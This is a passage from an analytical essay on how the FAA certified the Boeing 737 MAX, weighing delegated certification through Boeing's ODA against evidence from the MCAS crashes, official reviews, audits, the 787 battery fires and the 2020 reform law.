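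In its emergency directive of 7 November 2018, the FAA warned airlines that one false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain", and told crews to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The agency had named MCAS in a draft but removed it. Dickson later explained that the role of MCAS in the crash had still been unclear, and that an unfamiliar name might lead pilots to troubleshoot the software when they needed to stop the stabiliser.

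This is partly reasonable, because a crew in trouble needs a procedure more than an explanation. But Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House Committee that the signs of an MCAS failure were quite different from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. Pilots would therefore take longer to recognise it. The directive also required no training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information.

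An FAA analysis dated 11 December 2018 estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the 737 MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. That is about 193 deaths per crash, or nearly everyone on a full aircraft.

The estimate covered the whole life of the fleet and assumed that nobody would repair the software, so it did not mean that another crash was imminent. Boeing was already working on a repair, and in late November a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots that it might take about six weeks. If the fleet flew for 30 years, for example, 15 crashes would average one every two years. At that rate, the chance of a crash in any four months would be about 15%, and lower while the fleet was still small. An official who saw these numbers could have decided to wait for the repair.

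It would still have been a remarkable risk to accept with a new airliner. The FAA said publicly that it lacked the data to ground the aircraft, which is hard to reconcile with an internal estimate of 15 crashes. The repair was also late. The Ethiopian Airlines aircraft still had the old software when it crashed, fifteen weeks after the meeting with the American Airlines pilots.

The FAA received further warnings during those weeks. On 17 December Boeing acknowledged in a briefing that it had not reassessed the effects of MCAS failures after the 2016 redesign. It had also never tested in a simulator the combination of failures that could set off the software, or how all the resulting alarms would affect a crew. The FAA found no breach of its regulations in this. A draft review by its Boeing oversight office, dated 8 February 2019, also concluded that Boeing had complied. The draft was still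 with managers when the second aircraft crashed, and the FAA then abandoned it as "overtaken by events".

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the House staff in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the risk analysis. The staff asked whether the reliance on one sensor, the redesign, the lack of a new risk assessment and the broken alert had raised serious red flags for him. "No, it did not," he said, because the cockpit design was based on pilots intervening. He could not recall discussing the 737 MAX with Boeing between the crashes, although emails show that he and Beth Pasztor, who ran Boeing's ODA, had arranged a call about Lion Air in January 2019. The staff could not establish whether the call took place.

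These months are a flawed test of whether candour would have been enough, for two reasons. The first is that Boeing was still not being fully candid. After the Lion Air crash, the second technical pilot told the FAA that he had not previously known about the low-speed version of MCAS, and he caused Boeing to give the training group a misleading presentation about how MCAS had been left out of the group's report. The House staff also found no sign that the FAA had seen the 10-second simulator result, which might have mattered because the FAA's whole case for letting the aircraft fly was that pilots would respond in time.

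The second flaw is that grounding a fleet is a much bigger step than refusing to approve a design. Before certification, Boeing had to show that the aircraft met the rules, and a demand for a second sensor would have meant expense and delay. After certification, the FAA behaved as though it needed proof of danger before it could act. Officials who tolerated MCAS in January 2019 might have objected to it in 2016, when objecting would not have meant grounding a fleet.

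Even so, Bahrami's answer suggests that timing was not the only problem. After two crashes, he defended the assumption behind Boeing's design of MCAS, that the pilots were the backup. An honest account from Boeing in 2016 would probably have kept MCAS in the pilots' manuals and might have led to better training. It would have been much less likely to change the software, unless it had reached FAA officials who doubted that assumption and whose managers would support them.

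## How strong is the case for keeping delegation?

Candour from Boeing might not have been enough to make the 737 MAX safe, but it does not follow that the FAA should stop delegating. In January 2020 the Special Committee argued that it should carry on, mostly for reasons that apply to every manufacturer. Put in order, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Expertise in new aircraft technology is mainly in industry, and engineers who leave for the FAA gradually lose touch with it.
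2. The FAA does not have the staff to make every compliance finding itself.
3. Delegating routine findings frees FAA engineers to work on the newest and riskiest features.
4. Unit members are legally distinct from their employer when they act for the FAA, and the company has to shield them from commercial pressure.
5. American aviation has an excellent safety record under this system.
6. Radical change could therefore make flying more dangerous.

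The committee cautioned against anything that would "systematically dismantle" delegated authority. Its warning about "jeopardizing the remarkable level of safety" almost certainly means that people would die as a result, though the committee never wrote that.

### Expertise, staff and risk

The staffing claim is hard to dispute as a description of the FAA in 2019. Between 2013 and 2017, the Aircraft Certification Service issued 10,340 new approvals for making parts, 4,173 certificates for modifications to existing designs and 1,809 directives ordering safety measures. Including its other approvals, it issued nearly 20,000 documents, or about three a year for each of its roughly 1,340 employees. Many were small jobs, but the 737 MAX's single certificate took five years.

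However, the FAA's need for delegation reflects its budget as much as certification itself. The Special Committee wrote that the FAA would fall behind without delegation "or a significant increase in technical resources". DeFazio wanted more inspectors, with the aerospace industry paying for most of them, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The committee thought the FAA's funding might be too low but did not suggest that Congress increase it, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Certification Needs Tweaks, Not Overhaul, Special Committee Says*.

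More money could pay for more FAA engineers, but it would not give them an insider's knowledge of a new design. Industry's expertise is therefore a stronger argument for delegation than the FAA's lack of staff. However, industry did not have all the relevant expertise. The evidence that pilots can be slow to respond to malfunctions came largely from FAA and NASA studies, while Boeing relied on a figure from a flight-test guide.

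In principle, delegation lets the FAA concentrate on the greatest risks, but only if the FAA knows where those risks are. The committee acknowledged that information from the applicant was "crucial" for identifying them. Delegation also depends on trust in the designee, and the FAA's own order on type certification states that direct involvement becomes more valuable when "confidence in the designee is lacking". Yet the FAA handed over approval of the flight controls the year after it made Boeing promise that its unit's leaders would not advocate for the company.

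### Is it self-certification?

The Special Committee called the term "self-certification" inaccurate. It argued that delegation, "with strict FAA oversight", extends the rigour of FAA certification to other professionals and so multiplies the expertise available. It also pointed to the qualifications required. For example, unit members need eight years of engineering experience, and a unit's administrator needs at least five years of working with the FAA on similar projects. The administrator must also be a full-time employee of the company.

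The FAA issued the 737 MAX's type certificate, which Boeing had no power to issue itself, so "self-certification" is the wrong term for the approval of the whole aircraft. But it is close to the truth for many individual findings, where one Boeing employee produces the evidence that part of the design complies, another accepts it on the FAA's behalf, and no rule requires an FAA engineer to look at every such decision. Delegation multiplies expertise if the FAA's engineers then check a sample of the Boeing unit's work, because more people have examined the design, but not if they move on to something else, because Boeing's engineers have then only replaced them.

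The committee's rebuttal therefore rests on the strictness of the oversight and the independence of the unit members. On independence, it cited safeguards such as an anonymous online reporting tool. Aviation Week reported that the committee's co-chair, Lee Moak, told reporters it had no specific examples of undue pressure, but acknowledged that it had no mandate to investigate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, one of the bodies that briefed the committee, had published its finding of "signs of undue pressure" three months earlier. The committee recommended dealing with "concerns about potential undue pressure", which understates that finding.

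### What the safety record can show

The Special Committee's main statistic, the fall from 80.9 to 0.6 air carrier deaths per 100 million passengers between the 1996 and 2019 fiscal years, leaves out both 737 MAX crashes, probably because it covers only U.S. airlines. The second figure matches one in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Reduce Aviation Fatalities* (2019), which counts only deaths on "U.S.-owned" commercial carriers. Deaths caused by a fault in an American design would be included in that count only if they occurred on an American airline.

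The starting year also makes the improvement look larger. Fiscal 1996 included the crashes of TWA flight 800 and ValuJet flight 592, which together killed 340 people. Accident rates have fallen much less than the death rate, which dropped 135-fold. According to AeroSafety World's *NTSB Data Show Significant Drop in Accident Rates* (2020), US airlines had 0.030 fatal accidents per 100,000 flights from 1983 to 2000, and 0.006 per 100,000 flight hours since 2001. The units differ, but the average flight lasts more than an hour, so the improvement is at most fivefold.

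That is still a large gain, but it is weak evidence for delegation, which existed throughout. The committee credited a combination of technology, training, procedures and oversight. Its best argument from the record would be that safety kept improving after the 2005 rule expanded delegation, but airliners fly for decades, so most of those in service in 2019 probably had certificates that predated the rule. The committee named the 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X as Boeing programmes that had used the ODA. The 777X had not entered service, and the FAA had grounded the other two. Two aircraft are too few to judge a programme by, but they are more relevant to Boeing's ODA than a national average.

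#### The 737 MAX's accident rate

The 737 MAX's own accident rate before the grounding is a more direct check, although the number of flights has to be an estimate. Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft by the first crash, 600 days after certification. The grounding, another 135 days later, idled 385 aircraft, according to American Machinist's *FAA Under Fire for 737 MAX Certification Process*. If deliveries were steady within each period, the average fleet was 100 aircraft in the first and about 292 in the second. At an assumed five flights a day per aircraft, that gives

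(100 × 600 + 292 × 135) × 5 ≈ 500,000 flights,

and 2 fatal accidents ÷ 0.5 million flights = 4 per million flights.

| Comparison | Fatal accidents per million flights | 737 MAX estimate as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Large passenger aircraft worldwide, 2019 | 0.18 | about 22 |
| Airliners worldwide, five-year average | 0.33–0.40 | 10 to 12 |

The 2019 rate comes from the consultancy To70, as reported by Claims Journal (2020). The covering letter to the Joint Authorities Technical Review gives a five-year average of one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, which is the fairer comparison because 2019 was an unusually good year. Even if all 385 aircraft had flown five times a day since certification, which is impossible, the 737 MAX would have had about 1.4 fatal crashes per million flights, still more than three times the average.

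A rate calculated from only two accidents is uncertain. But at the five-year average rate of fatal crashes, the chance of two or more in 500,000 flights is between 1% and 2%, and these two involved the same software. American aviation could have a good safety record even if one American design was far more dangerous than other airliners.

The Special Committee also reported that data from US flights contained no incidents of runaway trim on the 737 MAX 8. This is better evidence that American crews had not encountered the malfunction than that they or their airlines managed the aircraft better. If so, we cannot tell from their safe flights how they would have handled it.

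### If everyone followed the process

The inspector general and, more narrowly, the Joint Authorities Technical Review supported the Special Committee's finding that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. But this finding is a weak defence of the system, because if they followed the process and the aircraft was still unsafe, following the process was not enough to make an aircraft safe. Gates reported that the inspector general similarly found the process inadequate for assessing new systems on older models.

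The Special Committee's findings point to gaps in the requirements that would have existed for other applicants too. No rule required Boeing to test MCAS for a mechanical failure combined with a human mistake, or to present an assessment of the whole aircraft's operational risk. A NASA official told the committee that every complex safety system will experience malfunctions and human error. A single failure might therefore be bad luck in a good process, but these gaps suggest that the process itself was flawed.

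It is also doubtful that Boeing and the FAA followed every rule. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not work out how the aircraft met one regulation on flight guidance, because its autopilot did not disconnect automatically when the stall warning shook the control column. The team also thought that MCAS and related functions might amount to a stall identification system, which makes a stall recognisable to the pilot. Under FAA guidance, such a system is unacceptable if a single failure can set it off, as one could on the 737 MAX. So whether MCAS complied may have depended partly on whether Boeing and the FAA called it a stall identification system. The team recommended that the FAA recheck the aircraft's compliance with three regulations.

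None of this counts specifically against delegation, but it damages the Special Committee's broader claim that the certification system was effective.

### The committee's answer

The Special Committee blamed old assumptions about pilots. Manufacturers design for an "average pilot" who will do the right thing at the right time, but the average pilot's skills may differ between countries. The committee thought that "the benefit of hindsight" had shown some of these assumptions to be out of date, and that the FAA could correct them within the existing system. Manufacturers would systematically analyse human errors, including mistakes in responding to broken equipment, and would test designs with pilots typical of those who would fly them. They would also give airlines a summary of their assumptions, so that airlines could watch for signs that any were wrong.

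This answer is good but incomplete. According to Aviation Week, if Boeing had allowed for crew errors, it would have rated the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor as more serious, which would probably have led to design changes. Better assumptions would help no matter who made the compliance finding.

But "hindsight" is too generous, because evidence of slow pilot responses was available before the FAA certified the 737 MAX. The Joint Authorities Technical Review cited FAA studies from 1997, 2002 and 2005, and a NASA study from 2013. Since this evidence came from American agencies, differences in training standards around the world don't fully explain the problem either.

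The FAA had been slow to correct known weaknesses before. In 2001 an advisory group recommended changes to the regulation and guidance on system safety assessments, and the FAA had not adopted them by 2019. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called the existing guidance "geriatric". The Special Committee acknowledged the general problem and attributed the fate of many earlier recommendations to "bureaucratic inertia or regulatory impediments". The fact that an error can be corrected is therefore only modestly reassuring.

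### Would a new certificate have helped?

The Special Committee's experts all said that a wholly new type certificate would not have made the 737 MAX safer. The committee asked the question in nearly all its interviews, but did not publish how many people answered or what each of them said. The organizations that gave it presentations included Boeing, Airbus, Gulfstream and Piper, which have an interest in being able to amend certificates. They also included pilots' unions, NASA and the National Transportation Safety Board, so this was not simply the manufacturers' view.

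The experts' argument was reasonable. The mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond to MCAS would have been just as mistaken on a new aircraft, and a new certificate would have meant re-examining many parts that had worked safely for years.

Yet a new certificate would have changed some things that mattered. The angle-of-attack sensors could not have been excluded from review as an unchanged part of the older 737. Unless the FAA granted an exemption, the whole aircraft would also have had to meet the latest regulation on crew alerts, which the 737 MAX met only in part. The FAA had no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements and may need a new certificate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended creating them. Nobody can be sure that a new certificate would have exposed the fault in MCAS, but the experts could not have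 known enough to answer with a flat "no".

### Cantwell's objections and the FAA's plan

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao the day after the Special Committee's report came out. In the letter, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell to Chao*, she welcomed the recommendations on safety management systems and the FAA's workforce, but thought the committee had defended a system "in clear need of improvement". She objected that it had:

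- approved of the FAA's decisions about how closely to involve itself, although the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought more involvement would probably have made MCAS safer
- concluded that controls protected unit members from undue pressure, despite evidence of such pressure
- ignored messages in which Boeing employees discussed keeping pilot training to a minimum

Her point about undue pressure is the strongest, because the committee had access to contrary evidence and had not itself investigated. She left out that the technical team had presented its view of the FAA's involvement as a "belief". The two reviews can also both be right, since the FAA may have followed its procedures in deciding what to delegate even if a different decision might have produced a safer aircraft. But that possibility would be a criticism of the procedures, which the Special Committee wanted to keep. The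 messages about training are evidence of Boeing's motives, which the committee's instructions gave it little reason to investigate.

Cantwell did not ask Chao to end delegation, and the FAA had no intention of doing so. In the FAA's *Response to Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), published that April, the agency welcomed the endorsement of delegation and set deadlines for a series of reforms:

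| Planned action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Propose a new rule on system safety assessments | November 2020 |
| Issue memos on reporting undue pressure and on contact between unit members and the FAA | December 2020 |
| Revise the FAA's order on ODA procedures | December 2021 |
| Propose a rule on safety management systems, including for manufacturers | December 2021 |

A new office would make delegation decisions more consistent, and an international team would study how changing one system could affect unchanged ones. The FAA was more hesitant to make manufacturers consider pilots' errors of skill when flying by hand. It worried that this might seem to push manufacturers towards fully autonomous aircraft, and promised a broader assessment instead. This reservation was important because MCAS operated only when the pilot was flying by hand.

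The FAA's plans for delegation covered guidance, training and communication, and still let the company choose its unit members. The plans were consistent with the Special Committee's diagnosis, but would do less to help if the problem was the company's power over those members.

### Support with a condition

The Joint Authorities Technical Review also accepted delegation, provided that the FAA was adequately engaged. Its support carries particular weight because its team included foreign authorities. It described delegation as common among aviation regulators and valued the expertise it provides. The Special Committee set a similar condition, writing that delegation "relies on effective standards, oversight, and communication".

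The two reviews differed on whether the FAA had met that condition. The Special Committee called the system "well controlled". The technical team found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were good enough. The technical team has the better evidence on this point because it had read the compliance documents.

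There is therefore still a case for letting industry engineers do much of the routine work after the 737 MAX, but not for leaving the American arrangement largely as it was. Neither review specified how much FAA engagement would be adequate. Without a standard, officials could keep believing the FAA was engaged enough until an accident showed that it wasn't.

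## Had the same weaknesses appeared before or elsewhere?

If the 737 MAX exposed faults in the American system of delegated certification, some of them should have appeared earlier or at other manufacturers, and many did. Before the crashes, the Department of Transportation's inspector general audited the ODA programme twice and found thin, badly targeted FAA oversight of companies whose products ranged from helicopters to cabin interiors. The evidence that other companies put pressure on their unit members is weaker, and neither audit traced an accident to a delegated approval.

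Representative Daniel Lipinski requested the first of two Department of Transportation OIG audits, *FAA Needs To Strengthen Its Risk Assessment and Oversight Approach* (2011), because he was concerned that companies could choose the people who acted for the FAA. Peter DeFazio, who later led the House investigation of the 737 MAX, requested the second, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process* (2015).

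| | 2011 audit | 2015 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | August 2009 to May 2011 | May 2014 to August 2015 |
| Companies | Boeing, Cessna, Bombardier-Learjet | Boeing, Bell, C&D Zodiac, General Electric, Gulfstream, PATS |
| FAA certification offices | 5 of 10 | The 6 that oversaw these companies |
| Recommendations | 6 | 9 |
| FAA's response | Agreed with 5, partly with 1 | Agreed with 6, partly with 3 |

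For the 2015 audit, the auditors picked five companies at random from the 46 manufacturers with ODAs, then added an engine maker. Boeing was therefore in the sample by chance. The auditors rarely said which company a finding came from, so it is often unclear whether a problem was Boeing's.

### Choosing and removing unit members

The FAA had approved every appointment to a company's delegated organisation under earlier programmes, but the ODA programme let a company choose its own unit members after about two years, or sooner if the FAA thought it was ready. In 2011 the auditors found that only three of the five FAA offices checked candidates' past performance in the agency's database. Staff disagreed about whether the checks had to continue after the first two years.

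At one manufacturer, a unit member found that an aircraft's fuel system complied with the rules. FAA engineers thought it clearly did not, and they insisted that the company remove him. Suspending him took nearly a year of discussions, during which he kept approving data for the FAA. The agency did not remove him permanently until after the auditors' visit.

The auditors also described a designee whose FAA evaluators had noted "a consistent lack of integrity" and advised against ever letting him represent the agency. The manufacturer made him a manager in its ODA. For another important position, FAA managers approved the candidate their own engineers had objected to most.

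All three cases seem to come from the same company. If that company was Boeing, they are early signs of trouble there and weak evidence about Cessna or Learjet. But the FAA had no clear procedure for removing a unit member from any ODA, and its managers had approved one of these appointments.

The FAA agreed to write a removal procedure but refused to keep a database of all unit members, which it called impractical. It offered instead to track only those removed for poor performance. The auditors pointed out that someone could perform badly for a long time and leave before the company acted.

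### Checking paperwork instead of risk

Some of the weaknesses were older than the ODA programme. The 2011 auditors reviewed the FAA's audits of delegated manufacturers from 2005 to 2008 and found 45 cases suggesting that the agency had not reviewed a certification plan carefully beforehand. In one, an FAA engineer had not noticed that a plan failed to show compliance with flight-control rules. In another, the manufacturer had no evidence that anyone had run critical tests on a new engine component. The auditors did not say how many plans the FAA had reviewed, so the count does not show how often such lapses happened. But the flight-control case shows that FAA engineers could miss a gap in a plan long before they saw Boeing's plans for MCAS.

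The FAA had tried to use a software tool, Risk Based Resource Targeting, to direct its engineers to the riskiest projects. Engineers answered questions about a project, and the tool rated the project's risk from 1 to 5. It originally gave a breach of the rules on critical flight controls the same weight as a missing no-smoking sign. It used no accident data and met only two of the nine principles in the FAA's own risk policy. The FAA made the tool mandatory in August 2008 and withdrew it a year later.

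By 2015 the FAA still had no risk-based tools for overseeing ODAs. Its teams had to complete an 18-item checklist every year and a fuller audit every two years. At five companies, about half of the 123 problems found in the fuller audits were minor, such as a company using its marketing name on a technical document. One company and the FAA took more than a year to resolve an issue with informal notes left in a project folder. Of the 159 FAA inspectors and engineers on the six teams, 70 did not do the minimum number of inspections in fiscal year 2014.

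One inspector was responsible for nearly 400 manufacturing unit members and reviewed the work of nine. The auditors' statistician thought that almost 60 would have been appropriate, which would give a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 90% confidence. For a random sample of nine, the margin is roughly

1.645 × √(0.25 ÷ 9) ≈ 0.27,

or 27 percentage points either way. Such a sample might catch a widespread problem but could easily miss one that affected a tenth of the unit. The inspector blamed limits on staff and travel. The company was probably Boeing, which had 395 manufacturing members in 2019.

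Oversight was poor at smaller companies too. Five of the six companies had unit members working at their suppliers, 411 people in all, 101 of them abroad. The FAA reviewed 16 of the 257 who belonged to the company with the most, and none of the other four companies' 154. If the largest group was Boeing's, as seems likely, the FAA paid more attention to Boeing's unit members at suppliers than to other companies', but still reviewed few of them.

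Staffing was also a general problem. Team leaders at four of the six FAA offices were worried about staffing and had projects waiting for approval. The FAA's staffing model used the average time spent on an ODA, regardless of its size, and left out the Boeing oversight office. One manager who asked for more staff was told to borrow some from another office, and the agreement took about six months to arrange.

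The steep fall in FAA enforcement that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found also occurred across the whole industry, not just at Boeing. An earlier GAO report found that manufacturers did more than 90% of certification work, according to AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*, but that figure doesn't measure the quality of the work.

AVweb's *GAO Criticizes FAA Designee Program* reported on an older GAO review of about 13,400 designees, including pilot examiners and doctors. The GAO found uneven monitoring, incomplete databases and overworked FAA staff, but no systematic safety problem. This is modest evidence for delegation, but it is of little use for judging ODAs, because doctors who examine pilots don't have a manufacturer's financial interest in selling aircraft.

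### What the FAA did about the warnings

After the 2011 audit, the FAA promised new guidance by September 2012 and trained most of its ODA teams in enforcement. In 2015 FAA officials told the auditors that some teams still believed they could not impose penalties. By then the agency was testing a new oversight process in one office and, according to AIN's *DOT IG Finds FAA Oversight Lacking* (2015), hoped to introduce it within months.

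The most important 2015 recommendation was for tools that would direct oversight to the highest risks. The FAA set itself a deadline of 31 March 2017, about three weeks after it certified the 737 MAX. It missed the deadline, and in 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG found that the agency had still not adopted a risk-based approach to overseeing ODAs. The federal listing *Develop and implement system-based evaluation criteria and risk-based tools* (2015) showed the recommendation as open in May 2024.

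The FAA has done better with the 14 recommendations the inspector general made after the crashes. By June 2026 only the two on the Changed Product Rule and the Aircraft Evaluation Group were still open, and neither would change who makes compliance findings. The auditors closed the other 12 once they were satisfied that the FAA had taken the action it promised, which doesn't prove that the action worked.

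Acting on the 2015 audit in time would probably not have been enough for the FAA to catch the problem with MCAS. The auditors wanted the agency to spend less time on individual projects and more on whether a company's processes were sound, and to be directly involved in novel designs. But Boeing had not presented MCAS as novel, so FAA engineers using a risk tool that relied on the company's description would have focused elsewhere. Better sampling of Boeing's unit might have helped more, since some of its members had already raised questions about the software.

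The audits are therefore stronger evidence of a general weakness in American oversight than of what caused the crashes. They show that the FAA did not supervise delegation well in at least some cases besides the 737 MAX.

### The 787 battery

The lithium-ion batteries that overheated on two 787s in January 2013 are the closest precedent for MCAS. The first incident occurred aboard a parked aircraft in Boston, and the National Transportation Safety Board's report on it, *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), describes how the fault passed certification.

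In Boston, a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells made that cell overheat uncontrollably, and the heat spread to the other seven. Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that a short circuit would make only the affected cell release smoke, without fire. It based this mainly on one test in 2006, in which the battery's maker, GS Yuasa, drove a nail into a cell. The neighbouring cells grew hotter but did not fail.

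That test was too easy. GS Yuasa used a pre-production battery, did not ground it as it would be on the aircraft, and did not test it at the maximum operating temperature. When investigators repeated the test at that temperature after the incidents, every cell failed.

Boeing also estimated that a cell would release gas or smoke about once in 10 million flight hours. It based the figure on about 14,000 industrial cells of a similar design, none of which had failed. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the conditions in which the two kinds of cell would operate. The 787 fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours when the second battery failed, so the actual rate was at least one in 26,000 hours, and

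10,000,000 ÷ 26,000 ≈ 385.

The failures were therefore nearly 400 times as frequent as Boeing had predicted. If Boeing's predicted rate had been right, the chance of two or more failures in 52,000 hours would have been about one in 74,000.

As with MCAS, Boeing relied on an optimistic assumption that it had not tested properly, and the people reviewing its safety assessment accepted the result. Whistleblowers later told Senate Commerce Committee staff that managers on both aircraft programmes had ignored warnings from specialised Boeing engineers. This looks like a Boeing problem, since the company made the same kind of mistake twice.

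But the battery case is also evidence that FAA engineers would not have done better. The FAA approved the first certification plan for the 787's electrical power system in December 2005 and a revised plan in January 2007, more than two years before Boeing had an ODA. Both Boeing's unit members and FAA engineers reviewed the safety assessment, and neither group noticed that it left out the worst effects of a short circuit.

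Boeing and the FAA had even misread the same rule. One of the FAA's special conditions required a design that ruled out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". According to an NTSB letter to the FAA, representatives of both testified at a hearing in April 2013 that they had applied this condition only to failures that caused smoke and fire. Under that reading, neither saw a need to test what would happen if one battery cell overheated.

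The NTSB recommended that FAA engineers make applicants justify their assumptions, and that the engineers trace each special condition to the tests meant to satisfy it. Both steps apply whether or not the reviewer works for the manufacturer. They would also have been useful for MCAS, where nobody traced the four-second assumption to evidence about airline pilots.

### Boeing's repeated failures to fix problems

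The 2015 settlement between Boeing and the FAA covered 13 cases involving six aircraft families, from the 737 to the 787. According to the FAA's *Settlement Agreement* (2015), the agency had classified most of them as "apparent failures of corrective action", which means it faulted Boeing's fixes as well as the original violations.

Boeing's $12 million settlement with the FAA was the second-largest for regulatory violations in the agency's history, according to Chew's *Boeing Was Just Hit With a $12 Million Fine* (2015). Yet it was less than the $13.6 million fine the FAA had proposed in 2012 for just one of the cases it covered. In that case, Boeing was late with instructions for installing fuel-tank safety equipment, according to AIN's *Boeing, FAA Reach Settlement on Regulatory Compliance Issues* (2015).

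In return for leniency, Boeing promised to make changes in 12 areas, including internal audits, supplier checks and the quality of the documents it sent to the FAA, and to report on them every year. The FAA also agreed that for two and a half years it would not seek civil penalties when one employee repeatedly signed off the same job falsely, with exceptions such as pressure from a superior. The FAA later charged Boeing $5.4 million, or 22.5% of the maximum, for falling short of its promises.

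The settlement is good evidence that Boeing had trouble correcting itself, but weaker evidence about delegation. It placed the obligations on Boeing rather than its ODA unit, and it mostly dealt with manufacturing, suppliers and late paperwork. Boeing would have had to do that work properly even if the FAA had made every compliance finding itself.

The ODA's record of corrective actions went back to 2009, and one of the later cases suggests that the settlement had not solved the problem. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA alleged that between November 2017 and July 2019, employees in two of Boeing's ODA units reported to managers who did not hold approved ODA positions. This was during the five years in which Boeing had promised to protect its ODA's independence. The FAA also alleged that Boeing put undue pressure on unit members between September 2018 and May 2019, a period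 that included both crashes.

The FAA said that these unit members had nevertheless "fulfilled their FAA responsibilities" and made sure that the aircraft were safe before issuing airworthiness certificates, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Blasts Boeing’s Commercial Operation For Ongoing Noncompliance*. If so, the members withstood the pressure, which supports delegation. But the pressure might have more effect on judging whether a design's assumptions are right, because that task is less definite than checking a finished aircraft against its approved design.

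### How unusual was Boeing?

The Joint Authorities Technical Review considered Boeing's ODA unusual because it could accept certification plans and because its manual relied on other procedures. Both findings are evidence against blaming the whole American system of delegation. But they implicate the FAA as well as Boeing, because the FAA had approved the manual and decided to let the ODA accept the plans.

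Evidence of undue pressure at other companies comes mainly from the 2015 audit. The FAA required ODA companies to audit themselves, and the auditors found employees' concerns about undue pressure in four of these self-audits. The auditors did not say whether the four came from different companies, how many employees had complained, or how serious the complaints were. If each came from a different company, at least three came from companies other than Boeing. The GE engineer's account to Senate staff of having conflicting duties is one more example. So Boeing was probably not the only company with the problem, but nobody has shown that it was as common or as severe anywhere else.

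The FAA required its teams to look for trends in these self-audits, but its offices did so in different ways and to different extents. The auditors called this a missed opportunity to find where oversight was most needed.

#### Too few companies to compare

Even a clean record at the other companies in the 2015 audit would prove little. Apart from Boeing, the auditors drew only four companies at random. Suppose that nine of the other 45 manufacturers with ODAs, a fifth of them, had a particular fault. The chance that none of the nine would be among the four is

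(36 ÷ 45) × (35 ÷ 44) × (34 ÷ 43) × (33 ÷ 42) ≈ 0.40.

The sample could therefore have missed a fairly common fault. Finding a fault at several companies is more informative, so the results on staffing and supplier oversight carry more weight than the lack of accidents.

A larger sample would not solve the main difficulty, because no other American company makes large airliners. Gulfstream and Cessna build business jets, Bell builds helicopters, and C&D Zodiac made cabin interiors. A mistaken assumption about pilots could be just as dangerous in a business jet, but fewer people would be on board, and the FAA would have far fewer unit members to supervise at the manufacturer.

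In 2011 the FAA said that it had created an office for Gulfstream similar to the one dedicated to Boeing, and it planned to assess both before setting up any more. By 2015 only Boeing had one. If the Gulfstream office had lasted, investigators could have checked whether it also became too close to the manufacturer it oversaw, which could have helped them separate Boeing's failings from those of its FAA office.

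## What happened when delegation was tightened, withdrawn and restored?

Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, so the best remaining comparison is between Boeing before and after the rules changed. Congress tightened the law on delegation in 2020, and the FAA took away part of Boeing's authority and later gave it back. The most alarming failure of those years came in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX that the FAA had almost certainly certified itself. This counts against the idea that unit members were the weak point, because if they had been, aircraft should have become safer once FAA inspectors took over their work.

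### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act became law on 27 December 2020. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, explains the Act's provisions. Most of the provisions on delegation correspond to a fault that the 737 MAX reviews had found.

| Fault | What the Act did | What it left open |
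|---|---|---|
| The FAA delegated approval of MCAS without testing the assumptions about pilots | The FAA must validate such assumptions before delegating findings on critical features | The FAA can exempt routine tasks |
| Boeing chose its own unit members | The FAA must approve each new one | Boeing still nominates, employs and pays them |
| Managers put pressure on unit members | Interference by supervisors is unlawful | The definition is narrow, and complaints go to the company first |
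| Unit members had trouble reaching FAA experts | Neither the company nor the FAA may stop them, and the FAA must assign them advisers | Members may raise a hazard but do not have to |
| Boeing withheld information | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical details | The FAA still depends on the manufacturer for the facts |
| Congress had pressed the FAA to delegate | Congress repealed the duty to delegate fully | The FAA can still delegate as much as before |
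| The FAA had too few specialists | Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep them | Authorising money does not provide it |
| FAA managers overruled specialists in Boeing's favour | Disputes go through a formal appeal | FAA managers still decide |

The provision on pilots comes closest to addressing the cause of the crashes. For any feature whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must check the assumptions about pilots before it delegates either the compliance findings or the review of the safety assessment. This is a condition on delegation, since the FAA can delegate the work after that check. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* incorrectly describes it as a ban on delegating novel features of critical components.

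MCAS would have qualified, since Boeing rated one of its failures as hazardous. The FAA would have had to examine the four-second response time before it handed the approval to Boeing's unit. It might have accepted the figure, which came from its own guidance. But according to Elias, the Act also requires companies that want to amend a certificate to support their assumptions about response times with tests or analysis that reflect the scientific consensus. Boeing would have struggled to support the four-second figure this way, because the FAA and NASA studies were evidence against it.

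Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any poor handling characteristic that they need software to correct, a description that nearly fits MCAS. They must report new information as they discover it. The maximum fine for hiding such details is only $1 million per violation, about 0.4% of the $243.6 million that Boeing estimated it had saved by avoiding simulator training. Congress may have done more good by targeting the motive for hiding them. It banned manufacturers from offering buyers financial incentives tied to pilot training, like the discount Boeing had promised Southwest.

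#### The people in the unit

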